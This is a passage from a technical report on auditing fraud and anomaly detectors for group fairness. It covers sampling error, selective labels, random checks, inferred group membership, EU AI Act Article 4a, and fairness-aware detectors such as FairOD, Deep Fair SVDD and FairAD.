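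For the group with five fraudsters, the interval for the TPR alone would run from 54% to almost 100%. In the running example, the four counts are 120, 40, 90 and 30, so the ordinary formula is only just acceptable. The bank data in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* has a 1% fraud rate. At that rate, a group making up 1% of 100,000 applications would have about 10 frauds, so the Bayesian method would be necessary.

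The starting assumption in the first step matters when flags are rare, and it can strongly affect the result when a group is very small. If a group has ten members and none has a flag, the method estimates its flag rate at 8.3% on average, above the 7% for the whole population in the running example. For the two-person group in Adult, the interval ran from −19 to +49 points with equal starting probabilities, and from about −24 to +1 with starting probabilities taken from the training data.

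*Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) uses information from reference groups to steady the estimates for small ones. This pulls the small group's rate towards the reference group's, which shrinks real gaps as well as those due to chance. Suppose a detector caught two of a small group's six fraudsters, a TPR of 33%, and the auditor added ten imaginary fraudsters caught at group A's rate of 75%. The estimated TPR would rise to 59%, and the gap would shrink from −42 points to −16.

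Some groups are too small for any test to show that a detector flags them less often than others. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if 90% of people overall receive a negative prediction, a group that receives only negative predictions needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant. The group has to be larger when flags are rarer. At the running example's overall flag rate of 7%, a group with no flags would need about 50 members, and at a rate of 1%, nearly 370. Too many flags are easier to detect than too few. If 10% of people overall are flagged, all three members of a group of three would be flagged by chance once in 1,000 times.

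### Why absolute gaps come out too large

Taking the absolute value of a measured gap makes the estimate too large on average. In repeated samples from the running example, the measured TPR gap would average zero because positive and negative errors cancel. Absolute values are never negative, so they cannot cancel. When the true gap is zero, the average absolute gap is about 0.8 standard errors, or 4.2 points for the TPR gap and 0.6 points for the flag-rate gap. The absolute TPR gap would exceed 5 points in about a third of audits, even though the detector's true TPR gap is zero.

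Averaging absolute gaps over several test samples does not remove this bias. An auditor can avoid it by averaging the signed gaps and taking the absolute value only afterwards, if at all.

Software tools often summarise differences among many groups as a single number, such as the difference between the highest and lowest rate or the average distance from the mean. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups and found that all six summaries they tested overstated the true differences. The bias grew as the groups became more numerous and therefore smaller. If 100 groups of 50 people all had a true rate of 80%, the highest and lowest measured rates would typically differ by nearly 30 percentage points. A model that is equally fair by age and by language could therefore look less fair by language if there were 15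 age groups and 40 language groups.

For the variance between groups, the bias has a simple form: the expected estimate equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the second term. With only two groups, this amounts to:

corrected gap² = measured gap² − standard error²

With the running example's standard error of 5.2 points, the correction reduces a measured TPR gap of 8 points to about 6. A measured gap of 4 points gives a negative result, which Lum and colleagues would set to zero. Doing so brings back a little of the upward bias, because it removes only the negative errors.

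Bootstrapping these summaries increases the error, because each new sample adds its own sampling error to that of the original data. In two simulations with 100 groups and no true differences, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance excluded zero in all 1,000 repetitions. Subtracting the sampling error once did not help. When Lum and colleagues subtracted it twice, once for each source, the intervals contained the true value in 99% of repetitions. When the groups did differ, the intervals contained the true value in 10–15% of repetitions without a correction and 93–95% with the double correction.

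The correction also changed the result on real data. Lum and colleagues trained an income predictor on Adult and compared TPRs across five racial groups and eight age groups, the smallest of which held 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero, which seemed to be strong evidence of unequal TPRs, but the double-corrected intervals included it. The discrepancy was particularly large for TPRs, which are estimated from fewer people than flag rates are.

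### When only flagged cases have labels

Larger samples reduce sampling error, but they do not help when investigators look only at flagged cases. In the running example, investigators would confirm 120 frauds in group A and 90 in group B and never learn about the other 70. Every known fraud would have been flagged, so the measured TPR would be 100% in both groups.

This is an example of selective labels, which exist only for cases that received a particular decision. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) considers lenders, who learn whether an applicant repays only if they approve the loan. The paper proves that an equal opportunity gap measured only on accepted applicants is always zero, whatever the true gap. It leaves out demographic parity because that measure needs no labels.

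In account-opening fraud, the flagged cases can be the ones without labels instead, because a bank that rejects an application never sees how the applicant would have used the account. If the bank learns only about frauds in accounts it opened, every fraud it knows of is one the detector missed. The measured TPR is then 0% in both groups, and the measured gap is again zero.

Usually some missed frauds surface later, through complaints or tip-offs, but not equally often in each group. Suppose 20% of group A's missed frauds come to light and 80% of group B's, perhaps because group B's victims are more likely to complain:

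| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters caught | 120 | 90 |
| Fraudsters missed | 40 | 30 |
| Missed fraudsters who surface later | 8 | 24 |
| Known fraudsters | 128 | 114 |
| Measured TPR | 93.8% | 78.9% |
| True TPR | 75% | 75% |

The true gap is zero, but the measured gap is −14.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −23 to −6. A significance test would therefore wrongly reject a gap of zero. The standard error accounts for sampling variation but not for undetected fraud.

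Selective labels can also hide a real gap. If the detector caught only 60 of group B's 120 fraudsters and 4 of the other 60 surfaced, group B's measured TPR would be 60 ÷ 64, or 93.8%, the same as group A's, and a true gap of −25 points would be measured as zero. Even if the same 20% of missed frauds surfaced in each group, the measured gap would be only about −10 points.

Some auditors fill in the missing labels with a model's predictions. For this approach Valdrighi and colleagues derive a formula that simplifies to:

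measured TPR = true TPR × actual number of anomalies ÷ number after filling in

In group A, a model that predicted only 8 of the 40 missed frauds would give an estimated true positive rate of 75% × 160 ÷ 128, or 93.8%, as before. The predictions don't have to identify the right people for the estimate to be correct, but their total must be right in each group, and the auditor didn't know that total to begin with.

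*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that measures that depend on the true outcome cannot be determined from selective labels without further assumptions. A common assumption is that, among people with the same recorded features, those with labels and those without have the same risk. The auditor can then use the outcomes of labeled people to estimate those of unlabeled people. But an anomaly detector with a fixed threshold flags either everyone with a given set of features or no one. No flagged person has the same features as an unflagged one, so the auditor's model must extrapolate from suspicious cases to ordinary ones.

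*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy calculated from observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

The auditor can instead report a range. If the auditor assumes only that the detector missed between 20 and 80 fraudsters in group A and between 15 and 60 in group B, each group's TPR could be anywhere from 60% to 86%, and the gap could be anywhere from −26 to +26 points. To narrow the range, the auditor needs stronger assumptions or new labels.

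### Random checks of unflagged cases

Investigators can get new labels by checking a random sample of people the detector did not flag. Group A has 7,488 unflagged people, including 40 fraudsters, and group B has 1,816, including 30. Checking 500 people in each group would find, on average, about 3 fraudsters in group A and 8 in group B.

To turn these finds into estimates, the auditor weights each one by 1 divided by the probability that the person was checked. For unflagged people in group A, that probability is 500 ÷ 7,488, so each find represents about 15 missed fraudsters, compared with about 3.6 in group B. Flagged people are always checked, so their weight is 1.

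| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters found by random checks | 3 | 8 |
| Weight per find | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| Estimated number missed | 45 | 29 |
| Estimated TPR | 120 ÷ 165 = 73% | 90 ÷ 119 = 76% |

The estimates are roughly right on average but very imprecise. Finding one fewer fraudster in group A would raise its estimated TPR from 73% to 80%, and there is a 6% chance of finding none, which would again give a misleading estimate of 100%. The 95% margin of error for the gap is about ±24 percentage points, compared with ±10 if the auditor knew every fraudster. To get these estimates, the operator would have to investigate 1,000 people in addition to the 696 it flagged, and about 989 of the 1,000 would be honest.

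Checking more people with scores just below the threshold can make the TPR estimate more precise, provided that everyone keeps some chance of selection. Suppose the top tenth of group A's unflagged people includes 30 of the 40 missed fraudsters. If investigators made 400 of the 500 checks in that tenth, each fraudster found there would have a weight of 1.9, while each one found among the other 6,740 people would have a weight of 67. Investigators would usually find no fraudsters in the larger group, and the estimated TPR would be about 80%. Finding just one there would lower the estimate to about 55%. Making about 180 checks in the top tenth and 320 in the rest would reduce the standard error of group A's TPR to 8 points, compared with 11 under simple random checks.

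Valdrighi and colleagues face the same trade-off when they weight past applicants to represent rejected ones. The weights become unstable when the probability of having a label is close to zero. They reduce this problem by combining applicants accepted under all earlier versions of the policy. Their algorithm also encourages exploration, accepting some people partly to learn their outcomes. In partly simulated environments, it achieved fairness comparable to a system with access to every label.

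Random checks also require very accurate investigators. If they wrongly labelled 1% of the honest people they checked as fraudsters, they would make about 5 such errors in each group. After weighting, these would count as about 75 missed fraudsters in group A and 18 in group B. The estimated TPRs would fall to 51% and 65%, creating a 14-point gap even though the error rate is small and the same in both groups. The distortion is greater in group A because its weights are larger and it has more honest people for each fraudster.

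### How past enforcement distorts base rates

The same lack of random checks distorts measured base rates. Suppose both groups have a true base rate of 2%, with 160 fraudsters in group A and 40 in group B, but investigators have long concentrated on group B. They check 800 people at random in each group, which is 10% of group A and 40% of group B, and find 16 frauds in each. The recorded rates are 0.2% and 0.8%, so fraud looks four times as common in group B.

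If the agency then divides its next 1,600 checks in proportion to the recorded rates, 320 go to group A and 1,280 to group B. Investigators would be expected to find about 6 and 26 frauds. The recorded rates become 0.08% and 1.28%, a sixteenfold difference, although nobody's behaviour has changed. A third round on the same rule would make the difference 64-fold.

Dividing the number of frauds found by the number of people checked, instead of by the number of people in the group, gives the correct 2% in both groups, but only because investigators chose people at random. When they check flagged people, the same division gives precision, which in the original running example is 23.4% in group A and 48.9% in group B. Both figures are far above the true base rates of 2% and 6%, and the difference between the groups appears about twofold when it is actually threefold. Detectors trained on such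 findings reproduce the distortion, which contributes to the feedback loop that Shekhar and colleagues warn about.

Training a detector on distorted labels can widen both gaps, but the equal opportunity gap may go undetected. The detector may flag group B more often, which would widen the measured flag-rate gap. Suppose retraining also raised the true TPR to 85% in group B and cut it to 50% in group A. If labels still came only from flagged cases, the measured TPR would remain at 100% in both groups and would not show the 35-point gap.

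The records can also make a visible gap in flag rates look justified. With equal true base rates, the flag rates in the running example give a bias amplification of 1.44, which suggests that the detector exaggerates group B's fraud. An auditor who instead used the fourfold difference in the records would get 1.44 ÷ 4 = 0.36 and conclude that the detector understates it. A small set of random checks, kept separate from the other labels, would provide a reference that past enforcement has not shaped.

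### Inferring group membership

Estimating either gap also requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, explain that this information may be missing because the law restricts its collection or people choose not to disclose it. Auditors in health and finance have therefore used classifiers that infer it from other data. A widely used method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group.

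The accuracy of such a classifier is a poor guide to the accuracy of the estimated gap. Suppose it misclassifies 10% of each group. Its "group B" then has 2,600 people, including 800 from group A. If errors within each group are unrelated to flags, the measured flag-rate gap falls from 2.8 to 1.9 points. But the classifier and the detector might both rely on postcode, which could make misclassified people more or less likely to be flagged. If the misclassified members of group A had a flag rate of 16% and those of group B had a rate of 4%, the measured gap would be 6.4 points, even though the classifier would still be 90% accurate. Kenfack and colleagues cite earlier work which found that neither the most accurate classifier nor one with equal error rates necessarily gives the best estimate of bias.

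Auditors can use each person's probability of belonging to a group instead of assigning everyone to one group. The weighted estimator counts a person with an 80% probability of being in group B as 0.8 of a member of B and 0.2 of a member of A. A linear estimator instead fits a line to flags against the probability of being in B and takes its slope as the gap.

The weighted estimator and the slope can give very different gaps. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 1,000 people each, group B makes up 20% of the first and 80% of the second, and the detector flags 6% of people in the first and 9% in the second. The weighted estimator gives flag rates of 6.6% for group A and 8.4% for group B, a gap of 1.8 points. The slope implies a gap of 5 points, because the flag rate rises 3 points when the probability of belonging to group B rises 60 points. The 1.8-point gap is correct if the detector treats neighbours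 from both groups alike, while the 5-point gap is correct if only group membership matters, with flag rates of 5% for group A and 10% for group B in both places. Both cases produce the same neighbourhood totals, so the totals can't show which gap is correct.

Which answer is closer therefore depends on whether flags and group membership are still related among people with the same inferred probability. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) lets auditors assume a range for the strength of that relationship and calculate how large the bias could be. In its simulations, modest ranges were enough to contain the true bias even in fairly extreme scenarios. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) bounds the true gap using a small sample of people whose group is known.

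Unequal base rates also make the TPR gap harder to estimate, because inferred probabilities of group membership that are correct for the whole population can be wrong for its fraudsters. Suppose fraud is three times as common in group B as in group A among people with the same inferred probability. Among people with an even chance of being in either group, a fraudster then has a 75% chance of being in group B. An auditor who used the population's probabilities would assign too many of the known fraudsters to group A. The sample with known groups would therefore need to include enough true anomalies, which are the hardest cases to find.

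### Testing with sensitive data under EU law

Collecting group membership directly avoids these errors but can conflict with data protection law. The EU restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not among them, but ordinary data protection rules still apply.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally made an exception for bias testing, but only for providers (the companies that develop AI systems) of systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a. The exception now also covers deployers (the organisations that use high-risk systems), as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A bank that buys a detector could therefore rely on the exception to test it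 on the bank's own customers.

The permission is exceptional. Outside the providers of high-risk systems, it applies only where the testing is strictly necessary because of biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The article gives special mention to systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as in the feedback from enforcement to labels. According to the text of *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, anyone using the exception must also meet six conditions:

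- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the purpose.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the sensitive data and protect it, including by pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under documented controls and duties of confidentiality.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
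- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

Under the first condition, an organisation has to explain why a substitute would not be good enough, so the weaknesses of inferred groups become legally relevant. Inference may not avoid the restrictions, because an estimate of someone's ethnicity could itself count as sensitive data. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would make it hard to give the records to an outside auditor, although the operator could calculate the gaps and share the totals. The deletion rule makes it harder to repeat the test later, when base rates or the detector may have changed.

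Article 4a permits deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, to carry out testing but explicitly does not require them to. It also does not solve the problem of missing labels. A bank with every customer's ethnicity on file could calculate its flag-rate gap immediately, but it would still have to look for missed frauds before it could estimate the TPR gap.

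## Adjusting a detector to close one gap

An operator who knows each person's group can close the demographic parity gap without retraining the detector by using a different threshold for each group. The effect on the equal opportunity gap depends on how the anomaly scores are distributed. In the running example, suppose that in both groups, scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for honest people and 2.32 for fraudsters, and a standard deviation of 1 for each. A single threshold of 1.645 then gives the usual TPR of 75% and FPR of 5%.

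### Thresholds that equalise flag rates

To flag 7% of each group, the operator needs thresholds of about 1.59 for group A and 1.86 for group B.

| | A, shared threshold | A, own threshold | B, shared threshold | B, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.645 | 1.59 | 1.645 | 1.86 |
| Flag rate | 6.4% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| TPR | 75% | 76.7% | 75% | 67.6% |
| FPR | 5% | 5.6% | 5% | 3.1% |
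| Precision | 23.4% | 21.9% | 48.9% | 58.0% |

The demographic parity gap falls from 2.8 points to zero, while the equal opportunity gap goes from zero to −9 points. The detector flags about 35 fewer honest people in group B and about 45 more in group A. The total number of flags rises from 696 to 700, but the number of fraudsters caught falls from 210 to 204.

A better detector makes the new gap larger. Suppose the detector ranks every fraudster above every honest person, and the operator can investigate 280 people, one for each fraudster. Flagging the 280 highest scores across both groups would catch every fraudster. To equalize flag rates, the operator would instead flag 224 people in group A and 56 in group B. That would catch all 160 of group A's fraudsters but only 56 of group B's 120, or 47%, and would wrongly flag 64 honest people in group A. With the same 280 flags, the detector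 with overlapping scores would catch 58% of group A's fraudsters and 39% of group B's, a gap about a third as wide.

In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) measured a similar trade-off on synthetic data. Separate thresholds cut the flag-rate gap from 10.6 points to 2.0 and reduced accuracy by about 2%, but the gap in equalised odds, which covers false positives as well as true ones, rose from 2.9 points to about 15. They also varied the base rates in the Adult census data. When the groups' base rates were 20% and 25%, making flag rates nearly equal reduced accuracy from 85.5% to 85.0%. At 15% and 40%, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. The loss of accuracy grew with the difference in base rates, as expected from the arithmetic, although their models learned from labels and these base rates are far higher than most fraud rates.

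### Thresholds that equalise true positive rates

Closing the equal opportunity gap requires labels. The operator sets each group's threshold so that the same share of known fraudsters, say 75%, scores above it in every group. Asiaee and Aryan credit Hardt and colleagues with proposing threshold adjustment to achieve equalised odds. Equal opportunity is easier to achieve because only the TPRs have to match.

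If the groups share an ROC curve, as in the running example, this procedure gives both groups the same threshold and leaves the flag-rate gap at 2.8 points. With different curves, it can make that gap much wider. Suppose group B's fraudsters are more careful and score 1.9 on average instead of 2.32:

| Adjustment | TPR, A and B | FPR, A and B | Flag rate, A and B | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
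| Shared threshold of 1.645 | 75%, 60% | 5%, 5% | 6.4%, 8.3% | 1.9 points |
| Lower B's threshold to 1.23 | 75%, 75% | 5%, 11.0% | 6.4%, 14.9% | 8.5 points |
| Raise A's threshold to 2.07 | 60%, 60% | 1.9%, 5% | 3.1%, 8.3% | 5.2 points |

Lowering group B's threshold catches 18 more fraudsters but flags 113 more honest people. Raising group A's threshold flags 240 fewer honest people but misses 24 more fraudsters. Either change closes the equal opportunity gap, more than doubles the demographic parity gap, and makes honest people in group B more likely to be flagged than honest people in group A.

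The same procedure can narrow both gaps if group B's scores are too high. Suppose everyone in group B, honest or not, scores 0.5 points higher because the group is small and its members look unusual. A shared threshold of 1.645 would catch 88% of the group's fraudsters, wrongly flag 12.6% of its honest members and produce a flag-rate gap of 10.7 points. Raising group B's threshold by 0.5 would bring its TPR back to 75% and its FPR back to 5%. The remaining flag-rate gap of 2.8 points would come entirely from the difference in base rates.

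An operator therefore needs to know why the TPRs differ before equalising them. Equalising means lowering group B's threshold if its fraudsters are careful, but raising it if the group's scores are inflated. Only raising the threshold also helps the group's honest members, because fewer of them are flagged.

### Thresholds after base rates change

Asiaee and Aryan prove that equal TPRs stay equal when base rates change, if each group's fraudsters and honest people keep behaving as before. The same share of a group's fraudsters still scores above each threshold, however many fraudsters the group has. The result would not hold for a detector retrained on new unlabelled data, because its scores could shift.

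Equal flag rates are less likely to last when base rates change. With thresholds of 1.59 and 1.86, a fall in group B's base rate from 6% to 4% would reduce its flag rate from 7.0% to 5.7% and open a gap of −1.3 points, while the TPR gap would still be −9. The flag rates would stay equal only if group B's base rate happened to change by 1.1 points for every 1-point change in group A's. In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the flag-rate gap ranged from near zero to more than 20 points as base rates moved, while the gap in equalised odds stayed at about 3.

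Their proposed remedy estimates the new base rates from unlabelled cases and then resets the thresholds. For a single threshold, this amounts to running the flag-rate formula backwards:

base rate = (flag rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

If group B's flag rate at the original threshold of 1.645 fell to 7.8%, the formula would give a base rate of (7.8 − 5) ÷ (75 − 5), or 4%. When anomalies are rare, a small error in the FPR can change this estimate considerably. An auditor who assumed an FPR of 6% instead of 5% would get 2.6%.

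An operator who only wants to restore parity hardly needs this estimate, because flag rates can be measured without labels. Asiaee and Aryan found that thresholds left a gap of 2.3 points when set without the correction and 2.0 points when set with it. The estimated base rates are more useful for predicting how many errors the new thresholds will cause.

### FairOD: parity without group membership at decision time

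Separate thresholds require the operator to know a person's group whenever the detector makes a decision. Shekhar and colleagues designed FairOD to avoid this. Its training uses group membership, but the finished network calculates scores from other features and applies one threshold to everyone. Training can therefore change a group's flag rate only by changing how those features affect scores. If members of group B send money abroad more often, for example, training may make foreign transfers count for less. This lowers scores equally for members of both groups who send money abroad, but not for members of group B who never do.

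FairOD targets the demographic parity gap and uses rankings as its substitute for the equal opportunity gap. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

loss = α × reconstruction + (1 − α) × parity + γ × ranking

The operator chooses α, between 0 and 1, and γ, which must be positive. The terms are:

- **Reconstruction:** Σ‖*X* − *G*(*X*)‖², where *G*(*X*) is the network's rebuilt version of case *X*. This is the ordinary autoencoder's loss.
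- **Parity:** the absolute correlation between anomaly score and group, |corr(*s*(*X*), group)|. It is zero when the groups' average scores match.
- **Ranking:** for each group, 1 − DCG ÷ (largest possible DCG), added over the groups. DCG, or discounted cumulative gain, is Σ(2^base score − 1) ÷ log₂(1 + rank), where the base score comes from an ordinary detector and the rank comes from FairOD.

The ranking term is zero when FairOD puts each group's members in the same order as the ordinary detector. Mistakes near the top increase it most, because a case's contribution is divided by 1 at rank 1, by 2 at rank 3 and by 4 at rank 15. Ranks change in jumps, so gradient-based training can't use them directly, and Shekhar and colleagues replaced them with a smooth approximation.

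The researchers tested FairOD on four real data sets and two synthetic ones, with about 5% true anomalies in each group. The real data covered high earners, people behind on credit-card payments, abusive tweets and internet advertisements. The advertisements had no demographic groups, so the researchers assigned them to two groups at random. They tried nine combinations of α and γ on each data set and chose the one that best balanced equal flag rates with preserved rankings, both of which can be measured without labels. They also used these as their main reported measures, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

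| Data set | Majority and minority groups | Flag rates, ordinary autoencoder | Flag rates, FairOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synth1 | simulated | 2.6%, 12.8% | 5.0%, 5.0% |
| Synth2 | simulated | 3.6%, 8.1% | 5.0%, 5.0% |
| Adult | men, women | 3.6%, 4.3% | 5.0%, 5.1% |
| Credit | over 25, 25 or under | 4.5%, 6.4% | 4.7%, 6.6% |
| Tweets | mainstream, African-American dialect | 3.7%, 10.2% | 4.9%, 5.3% |
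| Ads | random | 2.9%, 3.2% | 5.0%, 5.0% |

FairOD nearly closed the gap on five of the six data sets. On Credit, the gap fell only from 1.95 points to 1.92, although the paper describes parity as consistent across data sets. On Adult and Ads, the gap was small to begin with, and the ordinary autoencoder also flagged fewer people in total.

Detection performance barely fell. On Synth1, AUROC rose from 0.917 to 0.963 in the minority group and from 0.959 to 0.967 in the majority. Shekhar and colleagues attribute such gains to removing false flags from the minority. One of Synth1's two features differed between the groups but did not help predict anomalies, so reducing its influence improved both fairness and accuracy. The result for Tweets is less impressive than it looks from the flag rates, because AUROC was about 0.57 in both groups, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

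The ranking term also affected parity. When the researchers removed it, the flag rates on Tweets were 3.3% and 11.7%, further apart than with the ordinary autoencoder. They acknowledge that minimising the correlation does not guarantee that scores are independent of group.

These tests do not cover the case in which the two gaps conflict. With equal base rates, a flag-rate gap can come only from differences in TPR or FPR, so removing it need not harm equal opportunity. The tests therefore cannot show whether preserving rankings avoids the conflict, a question Shekhar and colleagues leave open. In the example with 280 flags, the TPR gap was 53 points even though the ranking was perfect.

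### Deep Fair SVDD: hiding the group from a second network

Zhang and Davidson (2021), in *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection*, also aimed for equal flag rates without using group membership at decision time. They adapted Deep SVDD, which scores each case by its distance from a central point. Their version, Deep Fair SVDD, adds a second network called a discriminator, and training works like a contest between the two:

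1. The detector learns to map normal cases close to the centre.
2. The discriminator learns to guess each person's group from the detector's output.
3. The detector trains again, this time to minimise *L*(SVDD) − λ × *L*(discriminator). The first term is mainly the average squared distance from the centre, and the second is the discriminator's error, so the detector benefits when the discriminator guesses badly.
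4. Steps 2 and 3 alternate until training settles.

The setting λ controls how strongly training favors hiding group membership over detecting anomalies. Zhang and Davidson varied it from 0.01 to 100 on four data sets. As λ rose, flag rates became more equal, and AUROC fell on every data set except CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They suggest that CelebA was an exception because its test data had equal numbers of men and women among both the normal cases and the anomalies, so the fairness requirement matched the actual makeup of the data.

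With λ at its default of 1, the lower flag rate was at least 80% of the higher one on all four data sets. On CelebA, the ordinary detector flagged 854 members of one sex and 1,146 of the other, and the fair one flagged 980 and 1,020. On COMPAS, the counts for the two racial groups went from 198 and 336 to 263 and 271. The two detectors flagged mostly the same cases, with an overlap of 70% on CelebA and 78% on COMPAS. Just balancing the number of training cases from each group helped only slightly, and on one data set it made the flag rates less equal.

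The comparison did not include TPRs by group, so it can't show what happened to the equal opportunity gap, but the training method gives some indication. It uses only normal cases, so if the discriminator can only guess, honest people's scores have the same distribution in both groups and the FPRs match. The method does not directly adjust the scores of fraudsters, who are not in the training data. Even if training succeeded completely, the running example would keep its 2.8-point flag-rate gap, because its FPRs are already equal.

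*Searching for Unfairness in Algorithms' Outputs*, a later paper by Davidson and Ravi, one of whom co-invented Deep Fair SVDD, found that the method's output looked fair for each group separately but often not for combinations of groups. They rebuilt the method and applied it to 50,000 CelebA images, encoding all 40 recorded attributes as 68 groups. They counted a combination as unfairly treated if its balance between flagged and unflagged people was more than 20% from the ideal. Deep Fair SVDD treated 48% of pairs of attributes unfairly, compared with 39% for ordinary Deep SVDD. For combinations of three attributes, the shares were 64% and 49%. Black men, Asian men and Hispanic men were among the most unequally treated combinations.

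The percentages count combinations rather than people, and many of the 40 attributes, such as glasses or a goatee, are not protected characteristics. Some combinations of three attributes probably contain few people, so their flag rates could miss the 20% tolerance by chance. But chance would affect the ordinary detector too, so it doesn't readily explain why the fair version did worse. The result also fits a weakness of parity that Dwork and colleagues called subset targeting, in which equal rates for a whole group hide unequal rates within it.

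An operator also cannot easily add every combination to the training. Even if all 40 attributes were binary, there would be 2^40 combinations, about a trillion, and Davidson and Ravi point out that each would need its own term in the loss. They also considered a system that investigates higher-scoring people for longer. When they weighted flags by score to reflect this, the fair detector treated 59% of pairs unfairly, compared with 37% for the ordinary one.

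### FairAD: mapping groups onto one distribution

Adversarial training is often unstable, because each network's target moves as the other learns. *Fairness-aware Anomaly Detection via Fair Projection* (NeurIPS 2025) uses a fixed target instead. Its detector, FairAD, maps each group's normal cases onto the same compact, bell-shaped distribution around zero, and a case's anomaly score is its distance from zero. Wu and colleagues use the name FairAD for a different detector.

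The main version of the method minimises:

Σ over groups of Sinkhorn(mapped cases, target points) + β × average reconstruction error

The Sinkhorn distance approximates the smallest total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. It is near zero when a group's mapped cases are spread like the target. The second term makes the network keep enough information to rebuild the original case. Without it, the network could make the groups match by ignoring each case's features, and its output would be useless for detecting anomalies. A second version of FairAD instead adds a direct penalty on differences between the groups' score distributions.

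FairAD also trains only on normal cases, and the paper is explicit about what this can achieve. Without further assumptions, it can guarantee only equal FPRs. To extend fairness to anomalies, the paper first assumes that a detector can learn from normal cases a score that correctly measures how abnormal the others are. It then makes two assumptions about gaps:

- The TPR gap is at most a small multiple of the gap among normal training cases.
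- The flag-rate gap for everyone, normal and anomalous, is also at most a small multiple of that gap.

The second assumption fails in the running example, where the gap among normal cases is zero, and so is any multiple of it, but the flag-rate gap is 2.8 points. If training completely removed the gap among normal cases, the assumptions would together imply both equalised odds and equal flag rates, which a useful detector cannot achieve when base rates differ. The two assumptions are plausible together only if the base rates are equal or nearly so.

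The paper's main tests met that condition, since anomalies made up half of each group's test cases. *Fairness-aware Anomaly Detection via Fair Projection* is nevertheless valuable because it measured both gaps for several detectors. These are the results when each group supplied the same number of training cases:

| Detector | COMPAS: flag-rate gap | COMPAS: TPR gap | Adult: flag-rate gap | Adult: TPR gap |
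|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 21.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Deep Fair SVDD | 8.3 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| FairOD | 5.5 | 1.5 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
| FairAD (main version) | 4.8 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

All the gaps are absolute values in percentage points, averaged over five runs. The flag-rate gap is also averaged over many thresholds, while the TPR gap is measured at a single threshold, the 95th percentile of the training scores, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

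Deep Fair SVDD cut the flag-rate gap by more than half on both data sets compared with Deep SVDD, but its TPR gap did not change on COMPAS and rose slightly on Adult. FairOD had a small TPR gap on COMPAS and a large one on Adult. When men outnumbered women by four to one in Adult's training data, FairOD's TPR gap reached 31.3 points, compared with 5.9 for Deep SVDD and 4.4 for FairAD. The two groups had equal base rates, so base rates cannot explain these failures. More likely, methods that change scores according to patterns in the training data do not always affect the two groups' anomalies equally.

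FairOD's results on Adult also depended heavily on the threshold. The lower flag rate was 32% of the higher one when the threshold was set at the 90th percentile of training scores, but 81% at the 95th. An operator who trained a detector for parity would still have to check parity at the threshold in use.

FairAD had the smallest flag-rate gaps in the table and the highest AUROC on both data sets, 0.64 on COMPAS and 0.72 on Adult. Adding anomalies to the training data, equal to 1% of the normal cases, lowered AUROC to 0.61 on COMPAS and left it at 0.72 on Adult. However, FairAD's developers ran the comparison, and they rebuilt Deep Fair SVDD from its published description because its code was unavailable. They also trained FairOD on normal cases alone, although Shekhar and colleagues designed it for mixed, unlabelled data.

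A small TPR gap can also accompany poor detection. Wu and colleagues compared detectors on four data sets and found that FairOD, Deep Fair SVDD and another fair method typically had small TPR gaps but tended to have lower TPRs and AUROC than ordinary detectors. A detector that catches 12% of one group's fraudsters and 10% of the other's has a gap of only 2 points, but it misses at least 88% of the fraudsters in each group.

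### The dispute over using group membership

Shekhar and colleagues reject separate thresholds even though these would satisfy their other requirements exactly. An operator could flag the top 5% of each group from an ordinary detector's ranking, which would equalise flag rates and preserve the ranking within each group without new training. They object that this treats people differently because of their group, and say that using group membership in a decision is unlawful in many settings, such as employment and housing. For the same reason, they left an earlier fair version of LOF out of their comparison. Asiaee and Aryan, by contrast, call group-specific thresholds a common practice and build their method on them. They treat the choice of fairness measure as a moral decision that mathematics can't settle.

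The legal claim does not automatically apply to fraud checks. Rules on hiring or housing may not cover a tax audit or a held payment, and laws differ between countries. An operator would need legal advice on the particular decision and characteristic, since the law may treat age differently from ethnicity.

The moral objection is that the operator sometimes investigates the less likely of two suspects instead of the more likely one. With the thresholds of 1.59 for group A and 1.86 for group B, the operator flags a person in group A who scores 1.7 but not a person in group B with the same score. Because fraud is more common in group B, the person in group B has about an 18% chance of being a fraudster, compared with about 7% for the person in group A.

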